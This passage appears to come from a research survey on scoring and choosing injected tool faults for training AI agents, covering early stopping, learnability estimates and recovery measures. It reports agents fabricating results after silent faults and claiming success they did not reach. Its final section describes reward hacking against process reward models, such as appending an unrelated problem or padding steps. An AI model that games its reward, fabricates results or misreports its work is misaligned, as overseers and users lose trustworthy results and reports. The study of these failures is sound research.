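Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, use control variates to choose among options, which is closer to choosing among faults. The goal in best-arm identification is to find the option with the highest average reward, at a set level of confidence, in as few trials as possible. Each trial also comes with a score from a predictive model. The model can produce any number of scores in advance, so they assume that the average score for each option is known. This corresponds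 to having unlimited short runs, so the number of trials needed is multiplied by 1−ρ².

Nobody knows ρ beforehand, and estimating it requires full runs. A simple estimate of ρ from a small sample also tends to make the remaining noise look too small, so the search may stop before it has separated the options. The PROBE algorithm estimates the remaining noise directly by regression and uses a cautious upper limit on it. It begins with a calibration batch for every option, then works in rounds, halving the tolerated error each time and dropping any option that trails the leader by more than that error.

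In simulations with eight options, PROBE needed more trials than a search without scores when the correlation was zero, and needed fewer only at correlations of about 0.4 and above. The scores in these tests ranked the options in the reverse of their true order, which did no harm because PROBE uses only how the scores vary within each option. A check could therefore overrate every silent fault and still be useful, as long as it separates better from worse responses to each one.

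Ma and colleagues also replayed real car-loan applications to choose between two pricing rules. A search that used only the revenue from each offer took about 105,000 offers on average.

| Source of the cheap score | Correlation with revenue under each rule | Offers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, with examples in the prompt | 0.28 and 0.01 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5, with examples in the prompt | 0.26 and 0.33 | 9.1% |
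| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on past applications | 0.73 and 0.71 | 50.5% |
| TabPFN, a predictor for tables of data | 0.82 and 0.76 | 61.4% |

Each saving is close to the average of the two squared correlations, as the theory predicts. Every version chose the better rule in all 3,000 repetitions. A general language model given a few examples was a weak proxy, while one trained on the task was a strong one.

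PROBE's calibration batch makes it impractical for faults. The batch requires 2 + 64 log(8K/δ)/κ² trials of each option, where K is the number of options, δ is the allowed chance of a wrong choice, and κ sets how cautious the noise limit is. For the booking task's 360 candidate faults, with δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, each fault needs 704 completed rollouts before the search begins. PROBE also looks for the single option with the highest average reward, whereas a trainer wants a varied set of faults with intermediate success rates.

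Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, have a goal more like the trainer's. They want to find many different failures of a robot or a self-driving system with few expensive tests, and they have a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator. For each candidate scenario, they consider similar scenarios nearby. They combine n paired results from both systems with k further results from the stand-in alone:

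estimate = average of (Y − βZ) over the n pairs + β × (average of Z over the k others)

The best β is the usual regression slope multiplied by k/(n+k). With this β, the variance is the same as in the formula for short and full runs, with N = n + k. Their method then gives priority to scenarios that are likely to fail and are far from those already tested.

Across the tasks tested, this method found up to twice as many failures as the competing methods. The stand-in system again helped more when its results correlated more strongly with the real system's. In a driving simulation, the correlation was about 0.15, β was close to zero, and the gain was small. In a test of how well a car's vision system detects other vehicles, the correlation was about 0.5. The rate of failures found in that test was 0.24 with the stand-in system, compared with 0.14 when the researchers instead drew extra predictions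 from their model of the real system. The squared correlations explain the contrast, because the stand-in system accounts for about 2% of the variance in the driving simulation and 25% in the vision test.

However, the Y values in this estimate are outputs of a model trained on real test results, not the results themselves, and Parashar and colleagues state that the correction doesn't remove that model's bias. A trainer who used the method to do fewer full runs would face the same problem. The trainer could still make use of neighbouring cases, though. A payment timeout at step 5 probably resembles one at step 6, so a few full runs could correct the scores for both.

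### Choosing which runs to finish

For the two-stage estimate, the trainer chooses at random which runs to finish, ignoring what is already known at the stopping point. In the booking example, the trip always fails if the payment stays unrepaired, so finishing such a run adds no information. If the trainer records those runs as failures at step 7 and finishes all the others, the estimate of p is exactly as precise as with full runs. This saves 8% of the agent steps for fault A, where a tenth of the runs end this way, and 41% for fault B, where half do.

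This works only if the check correctly identifies the payments that remain unrepaired. As a safeguard, the trainer could finish a random tenth of the runs that failed the check and count each as ten runs.

A trainer could replace a fixed check with a learned predictor that estimates the outcome of any unfinished run and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough.

### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

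Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, introduce one such predictor, Precog-RM. It compares a run with earlier runs of the same task whose outcomes are known. A standard text-embedding model first turns each action and each reply from the environment into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then condenses the whole run into a single point. The average position of the earlier successes gives a "pass" point, and the average position of the earlier failures gives a "fail" point. The predicted chance of success depends on the distances to the two:

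P(success) = e^(−d_pass) / (e^(−d_pass) + e^(−d_fail))

A run at distance 1 from the pass point and 3 from the fail point gets a predicted 0.88 chance of passing. Because the network has learned from many tasks to place successes and failures of the same task far apart, a new task needs only a few labelled runs and no further training. A second version learns from runs cut off at random points so that it can handle unfinished runs. Neither version reads the agent's private reasoning. Adding it did not improve predictions in a test on the one model that exposed it.

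Gill and colleagues collected 50 runs per task from three models on three benchmarks: BFCL, Tau2-Bench (the successor to TAU-Bench) and AgentClinic, in which the agent plays a doctor who questions a patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. In the table, a higher AUROC means the predictions separate successes from failures better. The last three columns cover unfinished runs that the predictor stopped at a confidence of 0.9.

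| Benchmark | AUROC, complete runs, about 33 labelled runs per task | AUROC, complete runs, 8 labelled runs per task | Runs stopped early | Accuracy of early stops | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92 | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| BFCL | 0.87–0.92 | 0.88 | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| AgentClinic | 0.78–0.87 | 0.78 | few | near chance | little |

Eight labelled runs are thus nearly as useful as 33. But the early predictions are overconfident. A predictor that stops only when its confidence reaches 90% should be right at least 90% of the time, but on Tau2-Bench it was right 84% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 80% roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74% on Tau2-Bench and 77% on BFCL.

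On AgentClinic, early predictions were close to chance at every threshold, but at a confidence of 0.8 the predictor stopped only 25% of runs, compared with 69% and 56% on the other benchmarks. Gill and colleagues trace the poor predictions to the final diagnosis, which depends on medical knowledge that never appears in the conversation. Removing the ability to order tests produced a confirmed fall in the success rate in only a minority of cases, so they evaluated the predictor on those alone. They also had the same model give its final diagnosis ten more times from completed interviews. Across the three models, 17% to 34% of interviews led to a substantial mix of right and wrong diagnoses, so even a perfect predictor that read the whole interview could reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95.

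That limit is well above chance, so random diagnoses can't fully explain the poor early predictions. The decisive answers or test results may come late. Either way, a predictor that watches only actions and replies is likely to struggle with silent faults. If the agent sees the $310 receipt and carries on without comment, the run looks the same whether the agent will later question the amount or has missed it.

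Precog-RM also needs past runs from the same kind of task. It worked fairly well on runs by a model it had not seen in training, with an average AUROC of about 0.80 after training on one other model and 0.84 after training on two. On a benchmark it had not seen, it did no better than the same network with random weights, and usually worse. Nobody has tested whether injected faults make runs too different from its training data for it to predict accurately.

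### What early stopping does to training

Gill and colleagues then used the predictor while training Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks. Training ran for 50 batches of 20 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. Once the predicted chance of success rose above the threshold or fell below one minus the threshold, the trainer stopped the rollout and used the predicted outcome as its reward. The other rollouts ran to the end and received their true reward. The labelled runs used for comparison came either from earlier batches of the same training run or from 16 rollouts per task that a larger model had produced in advance.

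| Labelled runs | Confidence threshold | Rollouts per group always completed | Compute saved | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | – | all 16 | – | 35.0% |
| Earlier batches | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Earlier batches | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Earlier batches | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Earlier batches | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| Made in advance | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
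| Made in advance | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The model passed 20.8% of the test tasks before training. The version that saved 47.3% of the compute therefore kept 78% of the improvement from ordinary training, the one that saved 63.0% kept 53%, and the most cautious version had no measurable loss.

Gill and colleagues describe the result at 47.3% as within one standard deviation of ordinary training. But each figure averages only three training runs, and the 3.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of several points. All five of the more aggressive versions scored below ordinary training, which suggests the loss is real. However, the table compares versions after equal numbers of batches, and a trainer could use the saved compute to run more batches. The savings for runs made in advance leave out the compute needed to make them,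 about 1,200 rollouts compared with 16,000 in the training run.

Completing four rollouts in every group guarantees that a quarter of the rewards are real and keeps supplying new labelled runs as the agent changes. The trainer completes the first four regardless of how they are going, so they are a fair sample. Any others that run to the end are a biased sample, because they are the ones for which the predictor's confidence was low.

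The benefit of the four full runs is hard to see in the results. At a threshold of 0.7, the average pass rate was about the same with and without them. Including them reduced the standard deviation across the three training runs from 6.1 points to 2.8, but three training runs are too few to rely on this difference.

The trainer mixes true rewards from the four completed rollouts with predicted rewards, but doesn't use the true rewards to correct the predictions as a control variate would. Gill and colleagues judged from a simulation that no correction was necessary. At a threshold of 0.8, the predicted rewards understated a group's average by only 0.04, though with an average absolute error of 0.16 to 0.18. Correcting within each group would probably make the estimates worse. If one prediction in six is wrong, the average error over four rollouts is uncertain by about 0.2, five times the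 bias the correction is meant to remove. Pooling the completed rollouts from ten batches, 800 in all, would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.014.

A more basic limitation for choosing faults is that Precog-RM can't score a task until it has seen both a success and a failure. Gill and colleagues discarded every task on which ten trial rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and evaluated the predictor only on tasks with at least five successes and five failures among the 50 runs. But a trainer first needs to find out whether a fault produces both outcomes. For a fault that the agent survives 10% of the time, that takes about 29 full rollouts, and Precog-RM can't shorten any of them.

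The predictor also estimates whether the whole run will succeed, not what can be learned from a fault. After a good repair of fault A, the true chance of finishing the trip is 0.4, and the outcome stays uncertain until the agent has dealt with the hotel and the receipts. With an accurate predictor, the run would continue almost to the end, although the trainer already has all the information it needs about the repair.

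### Early stopping in evaluation

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler predictor to reduce the cost of testing agents. It trains two classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, on more than 21,000 labelled runs by other agents on the same benchmarks. Each classifier is a large set of small decision trees that takes less than a millisecond to rate a step.

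The classifiers read three groups of features:

- Behaviour: how many actions of each kind the agent has taken, when it first edited or tested something, whether it repeats itself, and which errors it has met.
- Text: a compressed summary of the words in the task, the agent's actions and the replies.
- Reference solution, where the benchmark publishes one: how far the agent's work overlaps with the known answer.

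After every step, the classifiers estimate the chances of success and failure. If either estimate reaches its threshold, the run stops and the predicted result goes on the record. In every test, the classifiers had never seen the agent in question. For TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues also removed all runs that shared the agent's model or, in a separate test, its scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to its tools. They recommend the following thresholds:

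| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Average shift in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.95 | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

With only the failure classifier, the saving for an unfamiliar scaffold was 12.7%, so savings ranged from 13% to 26% overall. Lower thresholds save more steps but distort success rates more. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.75 saved 63.4% of the steps and shifted success rates by 4.1 points on average. At the recommended thresholds, the ranking of agents changed little, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

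Failure was much easier to predict than success. At these thresholds, the failure classifier was right 89% to 97% of the time. The success classifier was right 94% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but only 69% on TerminalBench with an unfamiliar scaffold, and on Toolathlon its confidence never reached the threshold for stopping a run. The booking example is similar. If the agent doesn't repair the payment at step 7, the trip fails, but even after a good repair it can still fail in the remaining 33 steps.

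Behaviour features were the most useful group. Removing them cut the saving on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 16.4%, while removing the reference solution cut it only to 24.7%. Removing only the features about errors and test results made no difference, because other features carried the same information. This is mildly encouraging for recovery scores, since the classifiers detect repeated actions and reactions to errors, among other things.

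Shi and colleagues intend the method for comparing versions of an agent during development, and advise running agents to the end for any score that will be published. An average shift of one or two points is acceptable over a benchmark of 500 tasks, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel. A fault curriculum would need accurate estimates for each fault, and mistakes cancel much less within a single fault. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers stopped 35% of runs and were wrong about 5% of those, or fewer than 2% of all runs. If most such mistakes fell on silent faults, the estimates for those faults could be far off even though the overall average looked fine. The classifiers had also learned from other agents' attempts at the same tasks, and a newly generated fault has no earlier attempts to learn from.

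### Correcting the check by kind of fault

All of these methods target final success or average reward. To rank faults by what they teach about recovery, a trainer could instead use the completed runs to correct the repair check. The final records show whether the payment was right in the end, regardless of mistakes with the hotel or the receipts. The early check should therefore correlate much better with the final payment result than with the success of the whole trip. If the agent repairs the payment half the time and the check errs 10% of the time in either direction, the correlation is 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is far above the fraction of a full run's compute that a short run uses.

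Nine three-step runs from a saved state for each of the 360 candidate faults would take 9,720 agent steps. Letting one of each nine continue to the end of the task would add about 6,300 steps, because the faults are spread over the task and about 18 steps remain on average. The total would be about 16,000 steps, roughly a seventh of what eight full rollouts per fault would take.

The trainer can learn almost nothing about a particular fault from one completed run, but with nine kinds of fault, there would be 40 completed runs of each kind. Suppose the check passes 90% of the runs with a wrong receipt, but the records show that only 50% ended with the right payment. With 40 runs, the trainer would measure that 40-point gap with a standard error of about 8 points, which is easily small enough to expose the bias.

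None of the four works tested this scheme. It assumes that the check errs about equally often for all faults of one kind, which may be false, since a wrong price is harder to notice when the agent never saw the fare. The records would also count a refund that was still open when the check ran, so part of the gap would come from late repairs rather than mistakes in the check.

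## Do noticing, retrying and repair track success?

An early score can replace full rollouts only if it is related to their results. It predicts success if, among runs with the same fault, those with higher early scores succeed more often. It ranks faults well if it picks out the faults worth training on. A score can do one without the other. If agents almost always notice a timeout but often miss a wrong receipt, noticing clearly separates the two faults, even if it doesn't affect whether the agent completes the trip.

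Kraishan recorded noticing, changes of plan and recovery separately in the same runs, so the results allow a rough check of both.

### How Kraishan measured each stage

The 24 tasks came from the multi-turn part of BFCL and included file management, share trading and travel booking. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary model from the same family. Every model attempted every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and silent corruption. Silent corruption returns a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list missing one item. One pair repeated all its trials with an extra instruction in the prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials across all models.

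Each fault took effect at most once, at a median of step 3. A missing tool or renamed parameter has no effect if the agent never calls the affected tool, which happened in more than a quarter of the trials with those faults. Kraishan excluded every trial in which the fault never took effect, leaving 1,694.

The stages had these definitions:

- **Noticing:** the language-model judge described earlier decided whether the agent treated the result as a problem, without knowing whether there was a fault.
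- **Changing plan:** the agent's next action used a different tool or different arguments from the failed one.
- **Recovery:** every field of the environment's final state matched the state that the same model reached in a fault-free run of the same task.

Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and Kraishan's own coding of 92 trials was 0.69. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.47 under a finer scheme that separated acknowledging an anomaly from explaining it away, so the analysis uses the yes-or-no verdict.

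Comparing each model's runs under a fault with its own fault-free runs avoids blaming the fault for a task the model could never do. But fault-free runs also often end in different states. They agree 63.3% of the time, so the baseline for recovery under a fault is 63.3%, not 100%.

| Condition | Noticed a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
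| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of trials anyway, they noticed only about 44% of the silent faults in the other trials. Yet the missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery.

### Noticing barely predicts recovery

Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These rates hide a small benefit from noticing, because the two groups of trials had different mixes of faults. Silent corruption, from which agents recovered relatively often, makes up about two thirds of the unnoticed trials but only a fifth of the noticed ones. The missing tool, which had the lowest recovery rate, is more common among the noticed trials. If noticing made no difference within any fault, agents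 should have recovered about three percentage points less often in the noticed trials than in the others.

When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high after noticing. When the comparison also held the model fixed, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

The correlation used in the break-even rule can be calculated from an odds ratio. Agents noticed 82% of all faults and recovered from 56%. At those rates, an odds ratio of 1.51 means that agents recovered from about 58% of the faults they noticed and 47% of those they didn't, a correlation of roughly 0.08. A ratio of 1.29 gives about 0.05. Adjusting the published rates only for the mix of faults gives about 0.03, which may be lower because Kraishan's statistical model also accounts for similarities between trials of the same task.

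The square of 0.08 is 0.006, so a short run scored on noticing would be worthwhile only if it used less than 1% of a full run's compute. In the booking example it uses 17.5%.

Measurement error makes the correlation look weaker than it is, but correcting for it probably wouldn't raise the correlation to the level the booking example requires. If the judge's verdicts correlated 0.7 with whether the agent really noticed, and the end-state comparison correlated only 0.5 with real success, the true correlation would be about 0.23. Its square, 0.05, is less than a third of what the example requires.

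Comparing the models leads to a similar conclusion. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups' recovery rates did not differ reliably. The extra prompt instruction to check each result briefly changed neither noticing nor recovery, so the trials can't show what would happen if training made agents notice more faults.

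The relationship is weak partly because these agents could succeed without noticing a fault. The formula that splits success into stages rules this out. Each fault occurred once and later calls worked normally, so an agent could continue without understanding what had gone wrong. Corruption also changed only the value that the tool returned, not the underlying records.

A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to recovery. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses failed software tasks and guides one further attempt. Across 257 tasks, it identified the cause in 65% of cases but recovered only 22%. On one set of tasks, the system and the strongest alternative each diagnosed 44.9% of failures correctly, but the system recovered 30.6% and the alternative 16.3%, presumably because the system gave better guidance after the diagnosis.

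The early part of a run can still contain useful evidence. Gill and colleagues' predictor uses all the actions and replies so far, and it was usually right about the tool-use runs it stopped early. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) proposes scoring unfinished programming runs with task-specific criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the failure, tested its edit or abandoned a bad hypothesis. Noticing is a much narrower signal than either of these.

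### Noticing separates faults that end states don't

Ranking gives a different result. Applying p(1−p) to Kraishan's pooled rates gives each fault a learnability based on recovery and another based on noticing.

| Fault | Learnability from recovery | Learnability from noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.241 | 0.077 |
| Missing tool | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| Renamed parameter | 0.242 | 0.080 |
| Silent corruption | 0.239 | 0.242 |

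A trainer who used recovery would have no reason to prefer any of the four faults. Fault-free runs would score 0.232, almost as much as the faults, because most of the variation in end states is unrelated to the faults. The formula also hides the one clear difference in recovery, between the timeout (59.6%) and the missing tool (39.9%). One rate is about as far above 50% as the other is below it, so they give nearly the same learnability.

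Silent corruption ranks far ahead when faults are scored by noticing. Under the two-standard-error rule used earlier, telling it apart from a timeout takes about 12 trials of each fault when scoring by noticing and about 30,000 when scoring by recovery.

The pooled rates exaggerate this advantage. A noticing rate of 58.8% could mean that agents notice a wrong value about that often in every task, or that they always notice it in some tasks and never in others. In the second case, each fault would have a learnability of zero. Kraishan's 95% confidence interval for silent faults runs from 45.7% to 71.2%, much wider than 374 independent trials would give, so the noticing rate clearly differs between tasks. The interval's width suggests that roughly two fifths of the variance lies between tasks, which leaves an average learnability of about 0.15 within a task. The same adjustment barely changes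 the 0.08 for explicit faults. Differences between models would reduce both figures further.

Agents noticed all three explicit faults equally often, so noticing rates also can't be used to tell them apart. But agents took about three times as many extra steps after a missing tool or renamed parameter as after a timeout. With those two faults, the hard part is choosing the next action, so a trainer would need to score that as well.

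### Whether the agent had anything to notice

A low noticing rate can mean that agents overlook evidence or that they never see any. *SSCBench* distinguishes between the two using four silent faults in simulated retail and airline customer service. The researchers included a test case only if the agent could use normal tool calls to see evidence against the false information before relying on it. They then checked whether the agent saw that evidence in time in each of 1,191 runs by five agents.

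In the fault closest to the payment example, the tool reports success but the reservation doesn't change. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. The table shows when each agent saw the unchanged reservation in its first run of each case.

| Agent | Before relying on the report | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 83% | 3% | 13% |
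| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 101 of the 141 runs, the agent treated the false report as true. It had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in 17 of these, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro believed the report every time, so they would get the same pass-or-fail score, even though Terra usually checked the reservation too late and V4 Pro never checked it.

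When the table's percentages are converted back into runs, agents relied on the false report in 17 of the 57 runs where they saw the reservation in time, and in all 84 of the other runs. The correlation between seeing the evidence in time and avoiding the error is about 0.76. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.08 for noticing, because it concerns whether the agent relied on the fault rather than whether it completed the task. Part of the correlation may also reflect differences between agents. However, an experiment supports the connection. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which the agent relied on the report rose from 76 to 115.

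For faults like this, a trainer could therefore score whether the agent reads the record before relying on it. A program can find that call in the log without interpreting the agent's words. This score would help less when the agent can already see the evidence. Another fault moved a return flight's date earlier, which contradicted the outbound date in the same reply, and all 149 runs relied on the wrong date. An agent that fails this way every time has something to learn, but learnability is zero whether the trainer scores noticing or final success.

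The timing of the score also matters. Of the 27 runs in which the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 ended with the agent no longer endorsing the false report. *SSCBench* calls this revision and distinguishes it from preventing the error or repairing its effects. A trainer who scored just after the fault would miss the revision, and one who scored at the end would miss that the agent had already told the customer something false.

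Learned judges are unreliable at making these distinctions. A language model given a description of the fault identified the first step at which the agent relied on it in only 49% of the relevant runs. The model also reported that the agent had relied on the fault in 16 of 20 runs where the agent hadn't. A judge that assumes an agent relied on a fault whenever one is present would score agents poorly on almost every silent fault, whatever they did.

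### What end states leave out

Kraishan's end-state comparison shows what an agent did to the environment but not what it told the user. If the booking agent reads a wrong hotel price and repeats it to the customer, the reservation may still be correct. This may be why silent corruption appears nearly harmless.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answer instead. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, totaling 2,100 runs with faults. A language model compared each answer with the known result and marked it as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported result stated as fact. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

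| Fault | What a retry does | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Returns degraded data again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Returns the same output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
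| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or record not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

These rates show much the same pattern as Kraishan's. Learnability based on correct answers is between 0.22 and 0.25 for eight of the nine faults. The exception is denied permission, from which agents almost never recovered. Learnability based on fabrication is 0.24 for partial data and at most 0.14 for the other faults.

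Kaynar and colleagues trace most fabrication to silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. To separate the effect of the reply's content from that of the fault, they kept the point of failure fixed and changed only the reply. The agent fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit denial.

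They also removed the agents' written reasoning. The rate of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. A trainer who recorded only whether answers were correct would have missed this effect. But fabrication is a grade for the final answer, so measuring it requires complete runs. These results therefore support a more detailed final check as much as a step-level one.

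Relying on the agent's words alone causes the opposite problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that carry out tasks involving personal apps and announce when they have finished. In 75.8% of their failures, the agents claimed success although the records showed otherwise. Language-model judges often accepted the confident closing message as true.

### When a retry is sensible

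Retrying is more strongly related to success than noticing is, but in some settings the relationship is negative. For faults that retrying can't fix, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed. Agents answered correctly in 45.1% of runs with at most one retry, 19.0% with two, and 10.9% with three or more. The correlation between retrying at least twice and answering correctly is about −0.22.

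The retries did not necessarily cause the failures. Agents may retry most when they have no other options, and runs with partial data fall mostly in the low-retry group because their calls never visibly fail. Persistent retrying was also associated with honesty. Of the runs with three or more retries, 82.2% ended in an honest failure and only 7.0% in a fabrication.

For temporary faults, retrying is the right response. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on faults that were either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. They counted a run as recovered if the agent retried successfully, found another route or correctly gave up when no route remained, whether or not it went on to complete the task. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, the average recovery rates were:

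| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

An explicit error is therefore easy to handle mainly when trying again fixes it.

Agents seldom seem to consider which kind of fault they face. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,302 tool calls with injected faults. The agent next called a different tool after 57% of them, called the same tool after 21%, and finished without another call after 22%. Only one of the agent set-ups recorded its reasoning at every planning step, and no agent distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one in the traces examined.

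They based the mix of faults on problems that users and developers had reported for public tools, and 91% of those problems were permanent. That share is probably too high for tools in everyday use, because people are more likely to report failures they can reproduce. The true share matters because an agent will learn to retry if most of its training faults are temporary, and to switch tools if most are permanent.

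A fixed check can't simply reward or penalise retries, because the same action may be reasonable once but not three times in a row. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of payment timeouts are permanent and a retry clears a temporary one half the time. The first retry works 25% of the time. If it fails, the chance that the fault is permanent rises to two thirds, so the second retry works 17% of the time. If that fails too, the third works 10% of the time.

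A check might instead look up whether the fault was temporary and mark the first retry right if it was and wrong if it wasn't. If half the faults were temporary, an agent that always retries once would score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. This gives the maximum learnability of 0.25, although the agent couldn't have known which kind of fault it faced. The score would measure luck, as final success does when tools fail at random.

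Retrying a payment also risks paying twice. To prevent duplicates, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds software that checks the external state before allowing a retry, and argues that evaluations should cover how safely an agent reached the final state.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score the decision to retry without rewarding luck. They count a retry as justified if there is proof that the first call never ran, or if the tool guarantees that repeated calls with the same identifier take effect only once. They also replay each decision in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent saw. An agent that pays again without either safeguard gets no credit for the retry decision, even if the first payment happened to fail.

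Small wording changes can still affect the result. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the environment labeled a spare one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two versions of the same timeout could therefore get very different recovery scores because of a label.

### The missing test of a fault ranking

No published experiment appears to have ranked faults by a recovery signal and then compared the ranking with full rollouts or with gains from training. The closest work uses such signals to steer training in other ways. *SEAL* (2026) labels the failures in each turn of a rollout and uses the labels to adjust what information the practice environment shows the agent and how much each rollout counts in the update. The reward is still the pass-or-fail result. Chen and colleagues use recovery measures to time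 the phases of their curriculum, but say these do not measure correctness.

A direct test would train a separate copy of the agent on each fault and compare the gains with the ranking. Until someone does this, the only check is a crude comparison of two studies. In Chen and colleagues' results, training added 10.5 points for wrong numbers, a silent fault that a ranking by noticing would put near the top, and 12.5 points for schema drift, which the same ranking would put near the bottom because agents nearly always notice it. The models, tasks and faults differed between the studies, and Chen and colleagues trained on all the faults together. Still, the mismatch fits Kraishan's finding that a renamed parameter is easy to notice but takes extra work to get around.

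## How agents and fault generators game step-level scores

The agents in the previous section were not rewarded for good recovery scores. Training makes any rewarded behaviour more likely, so when the score is the reward, it also encourages proxy gaming, which is behaviour that raises a score without improving what the score stands for.

How serious gaming is depends on how the trainer uses the score. If the score is part of the agent's reward, every update pushes the agent towards whatever the scorer accepts. If the score rewards a fault generator (a model that learns to write new faults), the generator drifts towards faults that merely look informative. If the trainer uses the score only to choose among existing faults and rewards the agent for final success, neither model gains from a wrong score, but the trainer may still run rollouts on the wrong faults.

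### Rewarding the agent with the score

The clearest cases come from mathematics. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained process reward models that judge each step of a solution and then the whole solution. It used them to reward a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training, and that model learned a different exploit for each way of turning the judgements into a reward.

In the simplest version, the reward was 1 if the scorer judged the whole solution correct and 0 otherwise. The model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. This reward used only the overall verdict, so a learned judge of final results can be gamed as badly as a learned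 judge of steps. Rahman and colleagues stopped this exploit with a format rule that allowed one answer and nothing after it. With the rule in place, the model trained with the best scorer averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded by checking answers against the known solutions.

A second version gave 60% of the reward for the overall verdict and 40% for the share of steps marked correct. The model began to split simple operations into many small steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. With one wrong step, the longer solution loses 0.010 of the reward (0.4/39), while the shorter one loses 0.021 (0.4/19). This small difference can matter because the trainer divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When every solution in a group gets the same overall verdict, the rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and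 the division magnifies that difference.

A third version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the model put the whole solution into a single step, which could earn 1 instead of a fraction. The scorer usually marked the first part of this long step as correct, so the model got the full step reward.

If a trainer rewards a booking agent for the share of its actions that are sensible after a payment timeout, the agent can raise its score by checking the payment status five times, since each check is harmless and counts as sensible.

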